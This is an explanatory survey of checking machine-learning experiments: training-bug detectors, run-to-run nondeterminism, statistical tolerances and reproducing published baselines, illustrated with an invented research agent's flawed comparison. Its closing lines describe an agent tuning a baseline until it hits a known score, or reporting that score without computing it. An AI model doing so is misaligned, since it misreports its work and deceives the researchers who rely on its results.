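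A research agent testing a new method would face more alarms of this last kind, because a new method is meant to differ from earlier programs. The baseline is easier to check, since its published code can supply the correct runs. TrainCheck typically slows training by less than 2%, but it can't monitor code that PyTorch has compiled for speed. It also stores only a short fingerprint of each array of numbers, which shows whether two arrays are equal but not how far apart they are, so it can't detect a badly chosen learning rate.

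Jiang and Huang write in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) that common ways of monitoring AI training still depend on coarse, noisy signals that help little in diagnosing errors.

### Comparison with a trusted implementation

If a second implementation exists, a tool can compare the intermediate values that the two programs compute. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that divide a model among several GPUs. Its reference is a simpler program that trains a small version of the same model on one GPU, where there is less to get wrong.

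TTrace gives both programs the same initial parameters and data and runs one training step. It records the numbers that enter and leave each part of the model, along with the gradients. It then joins the pieces from the different GPUs, so that each array has a counterpart in the reference. If A is an array from the reference and B its counterpart, their relative error is

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A = (3, 4) and B = (3, 4.1), the error is 0.1/5, or 2%.

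Even a correct distributed program differs slightly from the reference, because dividing a calculation among GPUs changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. In the common BF16 format, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. These small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a fixed threshold of this size would not work. TTrace runs the reference a second time, with its input changed by about as much as rounding would change it. The difference between the two reference runs shows how much error to expect at each point in the model, and TTrace reports a bug where the distributed program differs from the reference by much more.

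This works only if the model does not greatly amplify small errors. If each layer enlarged an error by 1%, 128 layers would multiply it by about 3.6. At 10% per layer, they would multiply it by almost 200,000, and rounding would look like a serious bug. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer layer, the type used in most language models, is likely to amplify errors only slightly before training begins. In their measurements, errors grew slowly over 128 layers. A correct distributed program stayed close to the expected error, while two real bugs produced errors about 100 times the BF16 rounding error.

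Once one part of the model is wrong, every later part receives wrong input. To find the faulty part, TTrace overwrites the input of each part with the same numbers in both programs, so an error in one part can't spread to later ones.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from NVIDIA's training software, and three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. With one bug, the loss curves differed by 3% only after 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training. TTrace found it in 54 seconds. However, the reference implementation has to fit on one device, and a new training method usually has no trusted second implementation. An agent could write one, but might repeat its own misunderstanding of the method.

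Finding defective hardware requires another kind of comparison, because the code may be correct. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) presents SDCHunter, which looks for faulty GPUs by replaying the exact training workload and data that triggered a failure. Generic hardware tests can miss faults that appear only with particular data. ByteDance used SDCHunter to deal with 40 such incidents.

### Silent errors in inference engines

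Inference engines can have silent bugs too. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a bug in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The model's answers remained fluent, but when asked for the total cost of a food order, it gave $100 with vLLM and $29 with a trusted library. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found that vLLM misused a mechanism that limits how far back in the text the model looks.

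Ekka, their diagnosis system, compares a suspect engine with a slower reference such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. The two programs often divide the same calculation differently. The reference may use three separate components where vLLM has one, for example. A language model therefore matches the components and writes code to put their outputs into the same form. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each component:

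R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the suspect engine's output and X_R is the reference's output, both in a low-precision number format. Y_R is the reference's output in a more precise format, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If low precision alone causes an error of 0.02 in the reference, an error of 0.03 in the suspect engine gives a ratio of 1.5, which is unremarkable. An error of 0.40 gives a ratio of 20. Ekka attributes the bug to the earliest component after which the ratio stays high.

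On a benchmark of real errors from vLLM and SGLang, Ekka found the cause in 80% of single attempts. In 88% of cases, at least one of five attempts succeeded. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers confirmed. Each case cost about $30. But Ekka needs a known symptom and prompts that reproduce it, so somebody has to suspect the engine first. It also covers only the model's calculations. Errors elsewhere in the engine, such as in request scheduling, were the largest group in Gu and colleagues' survey.

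### Injected bugs and real bugs

Developers often test debugging tools on injected bugs because they know where each one is and can create thousands. The resulting detection rates tend to overstate how well the tools work on real bugs. torchtest2 found 78% of the injected bugs, but flagged only five of the 27 real silent bugs in the two collections Gwardys examined. It should be able to detect a sixth, but he did not test it.

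Most of this gap is due to the choice of bugs. Each kind of bug that Gwardys injected had at least one check designed to catch it, and all of them affected the model, its loss or its optimizer. Programmers make mistakes throughout their code, and no check on a model can find a fault in the code that loads the data.

Testing a tool on programs it was trained on can also make its results look too good. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, studied classifiers that learn to recognise types of fault from measurements such as the loss and gradients. The data came from 5,542 training runs of 38 real programs with injected faults. Jahan compared two ways of splitting these runs into training and test sets. One allowed different runs of the same program to appear in both sets, while the other tested the classifiers only on programs they had not been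 trained on.

| Task | Chance | Familiar programs | New programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of fault | 25% | 46.9% | 27.9% |
| Six types of fault | 17% | 46.8% | 17.8% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each fault type. On new programs, the classifier did barely better than guessing, and the 95% confidence interval for four types, 23.2% to 31.9%, includes the 25% expected by chance. Jahan attributes the gap to features that identify the program instead of the fault. For example, faults in the loss function came from only 14 of the 38 programs, so a classifier that recognised one of the other 24 could rule out a loss function fault.

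All the bugs in Jahan's experiment were injected, so it does not measure how injected bugs differ from real ones. It shows how a tool can score well on injected bugs without learning to recognise them in other programs. Hand-written checks seem less prone to this, since torchtest2 detected 78% of the injected bugs both in the models used to improve it and in unseen models.

Injected bugs may also be easier to notice than real ones. Jahan labelled only faults that caused a statistically detectable change in the program's results, which excluded every fault in the initial weights. The real errors used to test TrainCheck were also selected, because Jiang, Zhou and colleagues could use only errors they were able to reproduce. Even if the 20 errors were a random sample, detecting 18 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 68% and 99%.

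None of these tools can detect the unequal token limits in the invented experiment, because none examines how the evaluation script scores answers. Both models could pass all the single-batch checks, both training runs could satisfy TrainCheck's invariants, and TTrace and Ekka would find no calculation errors.

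## Nondeterminism and tests by repeated runs

A researcher can check an experiment without a trusted second implementation by running it again and comparing the results, but has to know how closely the two runs should agree. Two training runs with the same code, data and settings can differ in score by more than the gain the researcher reports.

### Determinism, reproduction and replication

What a repeated experiment can show depends on what stays the same.

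| Property | What stays the same | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Code, data, seed and machine | Every bit of the result |
| Reproduction | Code and data | The result, within a stated margin |
| Replication | The method as described, with newly written code | The conclusion |

A program can be deterministic on one machine and give a different result on another type of GPU. An experiment can also be reproducible without being deterministic, for example if its scores vary by a few tenths of a point and the claimed gain is five points. Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses "replicability" for getting exactly the same result again, which the table calls determinism.

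### Random choices and rounding

Training programs use random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and apply dropout. A generator computes these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Runs also differ because of software libraries and hardware, and no seed controls those differences.

Most of these other differences are due to rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example:

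(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. Rounding errors in a neural network are usually far smaller, but a GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can change in several ways.

| Source | What varies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in the method | Initial weights, data order, dropout | Fix every seed |
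| Parallel data loading | The order in which processes deliver the data | Use one process or enforce an order |
| Parallel addition | Which GPU thread adds its number first | Use routines with a fixed order |
| Automatic choice of routines | The library times several routines and keeps the fastest | Allow only deterministic routines |
| Requests processed together | How the program divides each sum among processor cores | Use the same division for every batch size |
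| Number of GPUs | How the GPUs divide each sum | Keep the number fixed or use special routines |

Thinking Machines Lab disputes many engineers' view that parallel addition makes language models' answers vary. It argues that the calculations that produce an answer normally contain no sums whose order depends on which thread finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

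The main cause is variation in the number of requests the server processes together. With many requests, each core can calculate whole sums, but with few, the program may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy. In the example above, one core working from left to right gets 0. Two cores get 0.1 if one takes 0.1 and the other takes the two large numbers. Users cannot control how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

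### Experiments on run-to-run variation

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six image classifiers 2,304 times, in sets of 16 runs with the same settings, and fixed all the seeds in some sets. In one set with fixed seeds, the largest network, WideResNet, still scored between 77.3% and 80.2%, a range of 2.9 points. With free seeds, the range was 2.8 points. Both ranges are the largest found across 11 combinations of library versions, and the smallest range for WideResNet with fixed seeds was 1.6 points.

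Seeds mattered more for some small networks. LeNet5 had a range of at most 1.2 points with fixed seeds, but 90.4 points with free seeds, because four of the 16 runs learned almost nothing.

Pham and colleagues also show that a single run can mislead. Over 16 runs with fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. A researcher who ran each network once could have got 90.4% for ResNet56 and 91.4% for ResNet38, and wrongly concluded that ResNet38 was better. In their sample of 225 papers that trained and evaluated neural networks, only 19.5% reported repeated identical runs.

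Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured each source of nondeterminism separately. For each row of the table below, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times, varying only the source named.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 |
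| GPU library routines | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

If the first four sources acted independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47, but it was only 0.26. The last row suggests why, since changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can store produced almost as much variation as changing all the sources together.

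In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the accuracies were 25.7% and 25.6% after the first pass through the data, 41.3% and 30.9% after the third, and 90.0% and 90.1% at the end. Training amplifies any initial difference, so how large it was hardly matters by the end. This did not happen in linear models, which have no hidden layers.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) replicated this finding with 4,000 runs for each condition. In full-length training, one source of randomness caused as much variation as three combined. After only one pass through the data, a single source caused 25% to 40% less variation than all three.

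Zhuang and colleagues compared the effects of random choices in the method with those of nondeterminism from hardware and software. They found that two models can have nearly the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. For ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, models trained with the same seeds on ordinary GPUs disagreed on 14.7% of test images, and models trained with different seeds and deterministic routines disagreed on 14.9%. The standard deviations of accuracy were only 0.05 and 0.10 percentage points, respectively, because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

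Differences between runs cancel out less in small groups. In a set of celebrity photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was up to 3.3 times as large for older people as for the whole set. Older people make up about 22% of the training photographs. If the test photographs have a similar mix, the smaller sample alone would explain a factor of about two.

### Deterministic inference and training since 2025

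In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable token, which should have produced the same answer every time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used routines that divide sums in the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

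LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang engine that builds on these routines. vLLM now has a similar mode. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to models split across different numbers of GPUs. This also removes a cause of the probability mismatch in reinforcement learning.

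These modes do not yet guarantee determinism for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) processed the same text alone and in batches, whole and in pieces, and with and without stored intermediate results, then compared the outputs bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang passed between 209 and 447, depending on the engine and its settings. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed every comparison on seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes. A comparison may fail because of a difference too small to change the answer. Still, a researcher who needs identical outputs should test the mode on the model they plan to use.

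Determinism usually reduces speed. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that when one request needs a deterministic answer, the slower deterministic routines delay every request in its batch. *CoRun* (2026) avoids these routines by padding the work to a controlled shape, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than with them. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's account of its own system, reports almost no loss of speed.

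Determinism can slow training even more. *DASH* (2026) speeds up the deterministic gradient calculation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, by up to 1.28 times. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run that others can repeat bit for bit. The run took 29.5 days on six servers and used about 5% of the hardware's peak speed. At the usual utilisation, roughly ten times higher, it would have taken about three days.

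| Source | Setting | Reported cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inference with vLLM | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 |
| *LLM-42* | One of 11 requests needs determinism | 56% less throughput |
| *EigenAI* | Inference on the company's system | 1.8% more delay |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Training common image classifiers on a V100 GPU | 1% to 85% more GPU time |
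| *DASH* | Training with deterministic attention | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| *OPEN-1B* | Training a complete language model | About a tenth of the usual utilisation |

The rows are not directly comparable because they use different measures. The slowdown also depends on the hardware. In Zhuang and colleagues' worst case, a small network on an older GPU took about 7.5 times as long.

The expense can be worthwhile for an auditor who wants to confirm that a published model came from the stated code and data. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that such an audit may have to repeat the training on different hardware, and presents a method for getting identical results even when the hardware or the division of the model among GPUs changes. Such a method matters more as number formats become coarser. In the paper's measurements, training in a 4-bit format was more sensitive to the division among GPUs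 than training in the common 16-bit format.

### Fixed seeds and identical results

One test repeats a run with the same seed and requires identical results. It is most useful after refactoring, when a programmer rewrites code without intending to change what it does. It is also one way to do the ML Test Score's check that training is reproducible.

1. Run the old code twice with the same seed and compute a checksum of the trained parameters, a short number that almost certainly changes if any bit of them changes.
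2. If the two checksums differ, remove the remaining nondeterminism before going on.
3. Run the rewritten code with the same seed on the same machine.
4. If its checksum differs from the old one, the rewrite changed the calculation.

A checksum reveals changes whose effect on a score is too small to notice. If a research agent tidies up its training code and accidentally drops the last, incomplete batch of data, accuracy might move by a tenth of a point, well within the usual variation, but the checksum would almost certainly change. Checksums taken during training also show when two runs diverged. In the *OPEN-1B* run, computing them took about six seconds per training step.

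The test can also raise false alarms. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and one extra random draw changes every later draw, including those that shuffle the data. The program in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study in which a language model helped to run the experiments, uses a single random generator and draws from it in a documented order. Even so, GPU rounding made the losses of repeated runs differ by up to about 0.02, so a test for identical results would have failed on unchanged code.

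### Varied seeds and a stated interval

When exact agreement is impossible or too expensive, a researcher can vary the seed and require the new result to fall within a stated interval. If n runs of the reference have a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and the scores are roughly normal, another run should fall within

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rerun of an unchanged method should fall within m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n) 95% of the time, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of n earlier runs. The factor t allows for the uncertainty in s, and is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. The interval therefore extends 5.0 standard deviations on each side of the mean with three runs and 3.0 with five. A real improvement should fall outside the interval if it is large enough.

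The invented agent ran each method only once, so it has no value for s. It can calculate only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.71 × 0.29/1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 points for the baseline. The 95% interval runs from 68.2% to 73.8%, which includes the new method's 73.5%. But the new score is uncertain too. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.43² + 1.40²), or 2.0 points, and the interval for the gain would run from −1.4 to 6.4 points.

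Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, does not affect the difference. If the new model alone is right on b questions and the baseline alone on c, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, b − c is 25. The agent cannot calculate b + c from the two totals, but can find it by counting from the marks for individual questions.

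| Questions only one model gets right | b | c | Standard error, in points | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 213 | 188 | 2.0 | −1.4 to 6.4 |
| 225 | 125 | 100 | 1.5 | −0.4 to 5.4 |
| 125 | 75 | 50 | 1.1 | 0.3 to 4.7 |

The first row shows what to expect if the models' mistakes are unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. The 2.5-point gain is significant at the 5% level if there are at most 163 questions that only one model gets right.

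These intervals describe two particular trained models. A claim about the two training methods must also account for variation between seeds. If each method's accuracy on an unlimited supply of questions varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, comparing one run of each would add 2 × 0.5² to the variance of the difference. The standard error in the table's last row would rise from 1.1 to 1.3 points and the interval would become −0.1 to 5.1, so the gain would no longer be significant.

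Published values for this variation differ greatly. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs of one fine-tuning method on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

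With only three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The pattern also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation, because the low-scoring model omitted the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training recipes that were smaller than the gap between these seeds' scores.

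They also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, when scores have a standard deviation σ, each method needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs. For the invented gain of 2.5 points, this means four runs of each method if σ is 1 point, and about 65 if it is 4.4.

Researchers often cannot do that many runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most settings and three seeds for the most important one, where it compares each run of one method with the run of the other that has the same seed. But sharing a seed does not always make runs more alike. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, models whose initial weights differed by one bit disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for models with different seeds.

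*ReScraper* (2026) compares two sets of training text using five seeds for each. The lowest score with one set was above the highest with the other, which is strong evidence of a difference. But the paper varies the seeds only for the smallest model, so a reader has to assume that the variation is similar for the larger models.

### Errors that repeat

If the invented agent repeats the baseline experiment on a deterministic system, it gets 71.0% again, with the same 40 empty answers. Qin and colleagues likewise note that an inference engine can satisfy their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong output.

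Varying the seed does not reveal an error that every run shares either. Suppose the agent trains the baseline five times and gets 71.0%, 70.4%, 71.5%, 70.8% and 71.3%. The mean is 71.0% and the standard deviation is 0.43 points, so another run should fall between 69.7% and 72.3%. The new method's 73.5% is well above that range, so the gain looks like more than seed variation. But every baseline run used the same short token limit, and each may have lost about 40 answers as a result. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the score under that limit, but they would not recover the lost answers.

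Repeated runs can reveal intermittent faults, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude on one attempt and not the next. Repeated runs can reveal the unequal token limits only if the agent also changes the baseline's limit, which neither test requires.

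## Reproducing a published baseline

Before crediting a new method with an improvement, a researcher reruns the baseline and compares its score with the published one. If the rerun is clearly worse, the baseline may be weak, which may explain some or all of the improvement. This comparison can sometimes expose an error that all of an agent's runs share, which repeating the runs cannot do, because other people produced the published score with their own code and settings.

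McGreivy and Hakim (2024) define a weak baseline in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* as one whose performance the comparison underestimates. A baseline can become weak in four ways.

| Weakness | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Untuned | Searches for good settings for the new method but not for the baseline |
| Broken | Runs the baseline with a bug |
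| Outdated | Compares with an old method although a better one exists |
| Worse conditions | Gives the baseline a smaller model, less computing time or less room to answer |

The ML Test Score includes a related test, which checks that a simpler model is not better. Breck and colleagues recommend regularly training a very simple model, such as a linear one with few features, and comparing the production model with it. The comparison helps a team judge whether the complex model is worth its cost and confirms that the rest of the pipeline works. If the simple model is better, a production team still benefits because it can drop the expensive one, but a researcher loses a publishable result and so has less reason to look for faults in the baseline.

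### Old methods that caught up after tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used large-scale automatic tuning to compare several language model designs. The standard LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, beat more recent designs on two common text collections, contrary to the claims in the papers that introduced them. The researchers expected similar problems in machine translation, but noted that such careful tuning would take much more computation there because the datasets are larger.

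A study of recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users, had a similar result. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers at leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and they could get at least one of its datasets with the original split into training and test data. They asked the papers' authors for missing material and waited 30 days for it. Only seven of the 18 papers met both criteria.

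The researchers then compared the seven networks with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

One of the six was CMN, whose original paper did not report how the baselines were tuned. The hit rate was the share of test cases in which the held-out item was among the top five recommendations. On one dataset, CMN scored 0.807 and the similar-users method scored 0.821. On another, CMN scored 0.420, while recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 0.543. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

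The first of these studies newly tuned the simple methods but ran the networks with the settings from their papers. The comparison is fair only if the original researchers had tuned their own methods well, which seems likely, but the study did not check.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned older and newer methods equally. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and the methods differ mainly in their loss function. The researchers gave each of 13 losses 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data, then did ten training runs with the best settings. On bird photographs, networks trained with the contrastive loss from 2006 returned an image of the right species first in 68.1% of searches, compared with 67.3% for a loss from 2019. On car photographs, the newer loss led by 84.5% to 81.8%. Published papers had often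 claimed to more than double the accuracy of the 2006 method.

Some of the low scores for older losses seem to go back to a single paper from 2016. Its code used only half as many image pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of reporting new runs of the old methods.

Unequal conditions made other comparisons unfair. One widely cited paper used ResNet50, a newer network, while competing methods used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on the bird photographs, and GoogleNet scored 41.1%.

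### Equal accuracy or equal time

A speed comparison can also be unfair. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the velocity of a fluid vary in space and time. Standard programs solve them approximately on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate solution. Many papers report how much faster a trained neural network does the same job.

McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for such comparisons. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the problem. Without the first rule, a researcher could run the same program on a fine grid and a coarse grid and count the coarse run as a large speedup, even though it is less accurate.

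Two researchers found 76 articles on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a standard method. Sixty of them, or 79%, broke at least one rule for fair comparison. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

They also repeated the comparisons from ten articles, mostly highly cited ones, with stronger baselines. The standard method did better in seven cases. One paper had reported that its network was 24 times faster than the baseline, but the network was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. Another network still did better, but its advantage fell from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of seven.

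Researchers tend to audit a field because they already distrust its results, so these rates do not apply to machine learning as a whole. But they show that reviewers at good conferences and journals accepted many papers with weak baselines.

### Language models and reasoning

The same problem has since appeared in work on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models with one evaluation program. They averaged ten runs on the small AIME and AMC competition tests and three on larger tests. Several of the models started from R1-Distill, a small reasoning model by DeepSeek.

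| Model | AIME 2024 score | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

The paper behind the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the new evaluation found no significant gain. It did find that DeepScaleR's improvement was significant across the tests. Reinforcement learning also gave significant gains when it started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

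Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than official releases or standardised evaluations did. One paper reported that training a model with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a starting score of 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gain to about six points.

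This subtraction combines scores from two evaluation programs, and the better program might have raised the trained model's score too. Settling this would require evaluating both models again, but the papers' trained models had not been released. The discrepancy makes the claims uncertain but doesn't disprove them. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links conflicting conclusions about such methods to how well the model suits the task, so a faulty baseline may not be the only explanation.

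The standard way to train a reasoning model is to fine-tune it on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Researchers have reported better results from several newer methods that mix the two stages. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the apparent gain to two silent bugs in the software used for the baselines.

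The larger bug was in the DeepSpeed library. To save memory, a training program splits each batch into small parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, it received only the first part's gradient. With eight parts, the model would learn from an eighth of the data at each step. The second bug, like the averaging error in Keras, gave short and long batches equal weight.

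| Fine-tuned baseline | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4% |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate implementation in another framework | 53.8% |

The newer methods ran in a framework that does not use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the scores of the standard method used as the baseline. With a correct first stage, that method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, while the best reported average among five newer methods was 53.2%. On tests outside mathematics, one newer method still scored higher, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

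Limozin and colleagues also reran two of the newer methods once each. One of them, LUFFY, scored 46.3% instead of its published 50.1%, a shortfall that would itself need explaining. Their main conclusion does not depend on this run, because the corrected standard method also beats LUFFY's published score.

### The procedure and its tolerance

A rerun can serve as a check only if the researcher decides in advance what counts as agreement.

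1. Write down the conditions behind the published score: the version of the data, the prompt, the metric, the output limit and the number of runs.
2. Set a tolerance, the largest gap that chance could plausibly explain.
3. Run the baseline under the published conditions.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, find the cause before comparing the baseline with anything else.
5. Tune the baseline and the new method with equal budgets on validation data, then test both under the same conditions.
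6. Report the published score, the rerun's score and the gap, even if the gap is small.

Each condition in the first step can change the score. The official score of 55.4% for the model in the random-reward example was measured on the full MATH dataset with four worked examples in the prompt, so it can't be used as a reference for MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving out a model's usual prompt template lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions, and that short output limits cut off answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to eight points.

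The tolerance depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the published score and the rerun each come from one run on the same questions, and single runs have a standard deviation of σ, then 95% of gaps due to chance are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ

If the original paper used a different sample of questions, the tolerance has to be wider, since one sample may be harder than the other. The figures below are for a baseline with a true score of 74% and tests of 1,000 questions.

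| Questions in the two runs | σ, in points | Tolerance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| The same | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Different samples of the same kind | 0.5 | 4.1 |

The tolerance should also be smaller than the gain claimed for the new method. With a tolerance of 4.1 points, a baseline could lose three points to a bug and still pass, and those three points could account for all of a 2.5-point gain. In that case, the researcher needs the original questions or more runs. A rerun that scores far above the published figure also needs an explanation, such as test questions in the training data.

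Researchers can give each method an equal tuning budget by matching either the number of trials or the computing time. Matching trials favours a method with few settings, because the trials cover its possibilities more thoroughly, while matching computing time favours a method that trains quickly. Either rule is better than spending the whole budget on the new method, especially if the agent also reports only its best run. A researcher can state which rule applied and how many trials each method received.

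### The three-point gap in the invented experiment

Against the published baseline score of 74.0%, the invented agent's gain of 2.5 points becomes a deficit of half a point.

This does not show that the new method is worse, because the published score comes from somebody else's evaluation and half a point is well within chance. The agent should compare the published 74.0% for the baseline with its own 71.0%. If the published run used the same questions, this three-point gap exceeds the tolerance whether σ is 0.5 or 1 point, and the agent has to look for a cause before it claims anything.

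Sorting the baseline's wrong answers by type would quickly reveal the 40 empty ones, and investigating those would lead the agent to the unequal token limits. The agent would then have to evaluate both methods again with the longer limit.

A reader who has only the finished paper can start this check by looking up the baseline's published score. Finding the cause of a mismatch requires the agent's files.

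### When the published score is wrong or missing

Matching a published baseline score shows that a rerun is faithful to the original, but the original may have been badly tuned. The published baseline for SRFT, a newer method for training reasoning models, scored 49.7%. Limozin and colleagues reran it with the published settings and got 48.3%, close enough to pass many tolerances. But the baseline's learning rate was a tenth of the one in comparable papers. With those papers' settings, the baseline scored 53.8%, and SRFT's lead over the rerun baseline shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

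Researchers who use the same faulty library will also reproduce each other's errors, so Limozin and colleagues recommend checking results in independently written frameworks. Their own repaired baseline matched a separate implementation to within 0.2 points. A published score can also be too high if the original paper reported its luckiest run, and a correct rerun will then score lower. The sixth step of the procedure matters most in such cases because it lets readers judge the gap for themselves.

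A published score is a weaker reference if it comes from a different evaluation program. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models with two programs and kept everything else the same. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, but the second scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. An agent therefore can't measure the difference between programs on one model and assume the same correction will work for another. It has to run the original program or treat the published score as a rough guide.

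A new question may have no published score. The agent can first run its baseline, with the same code, on an older benchmark that has a published score, and move to the new data only if the scores agree. This tests the training and evaluation code but not the handling of the new data. At a minimum, the baseline should beat a very simple model, as in the production test. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers explain how they chose a baseline, consult experts in the field if they are unsure which is best, and admit any remaining doubt.

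### Agents that know the expected score

An agent that knows the published score is 74.0% can change the settings until the baseline reaches that number and then stop, even if the match comes from two errors that cancel out. It can also report 74.0% without having computed it.

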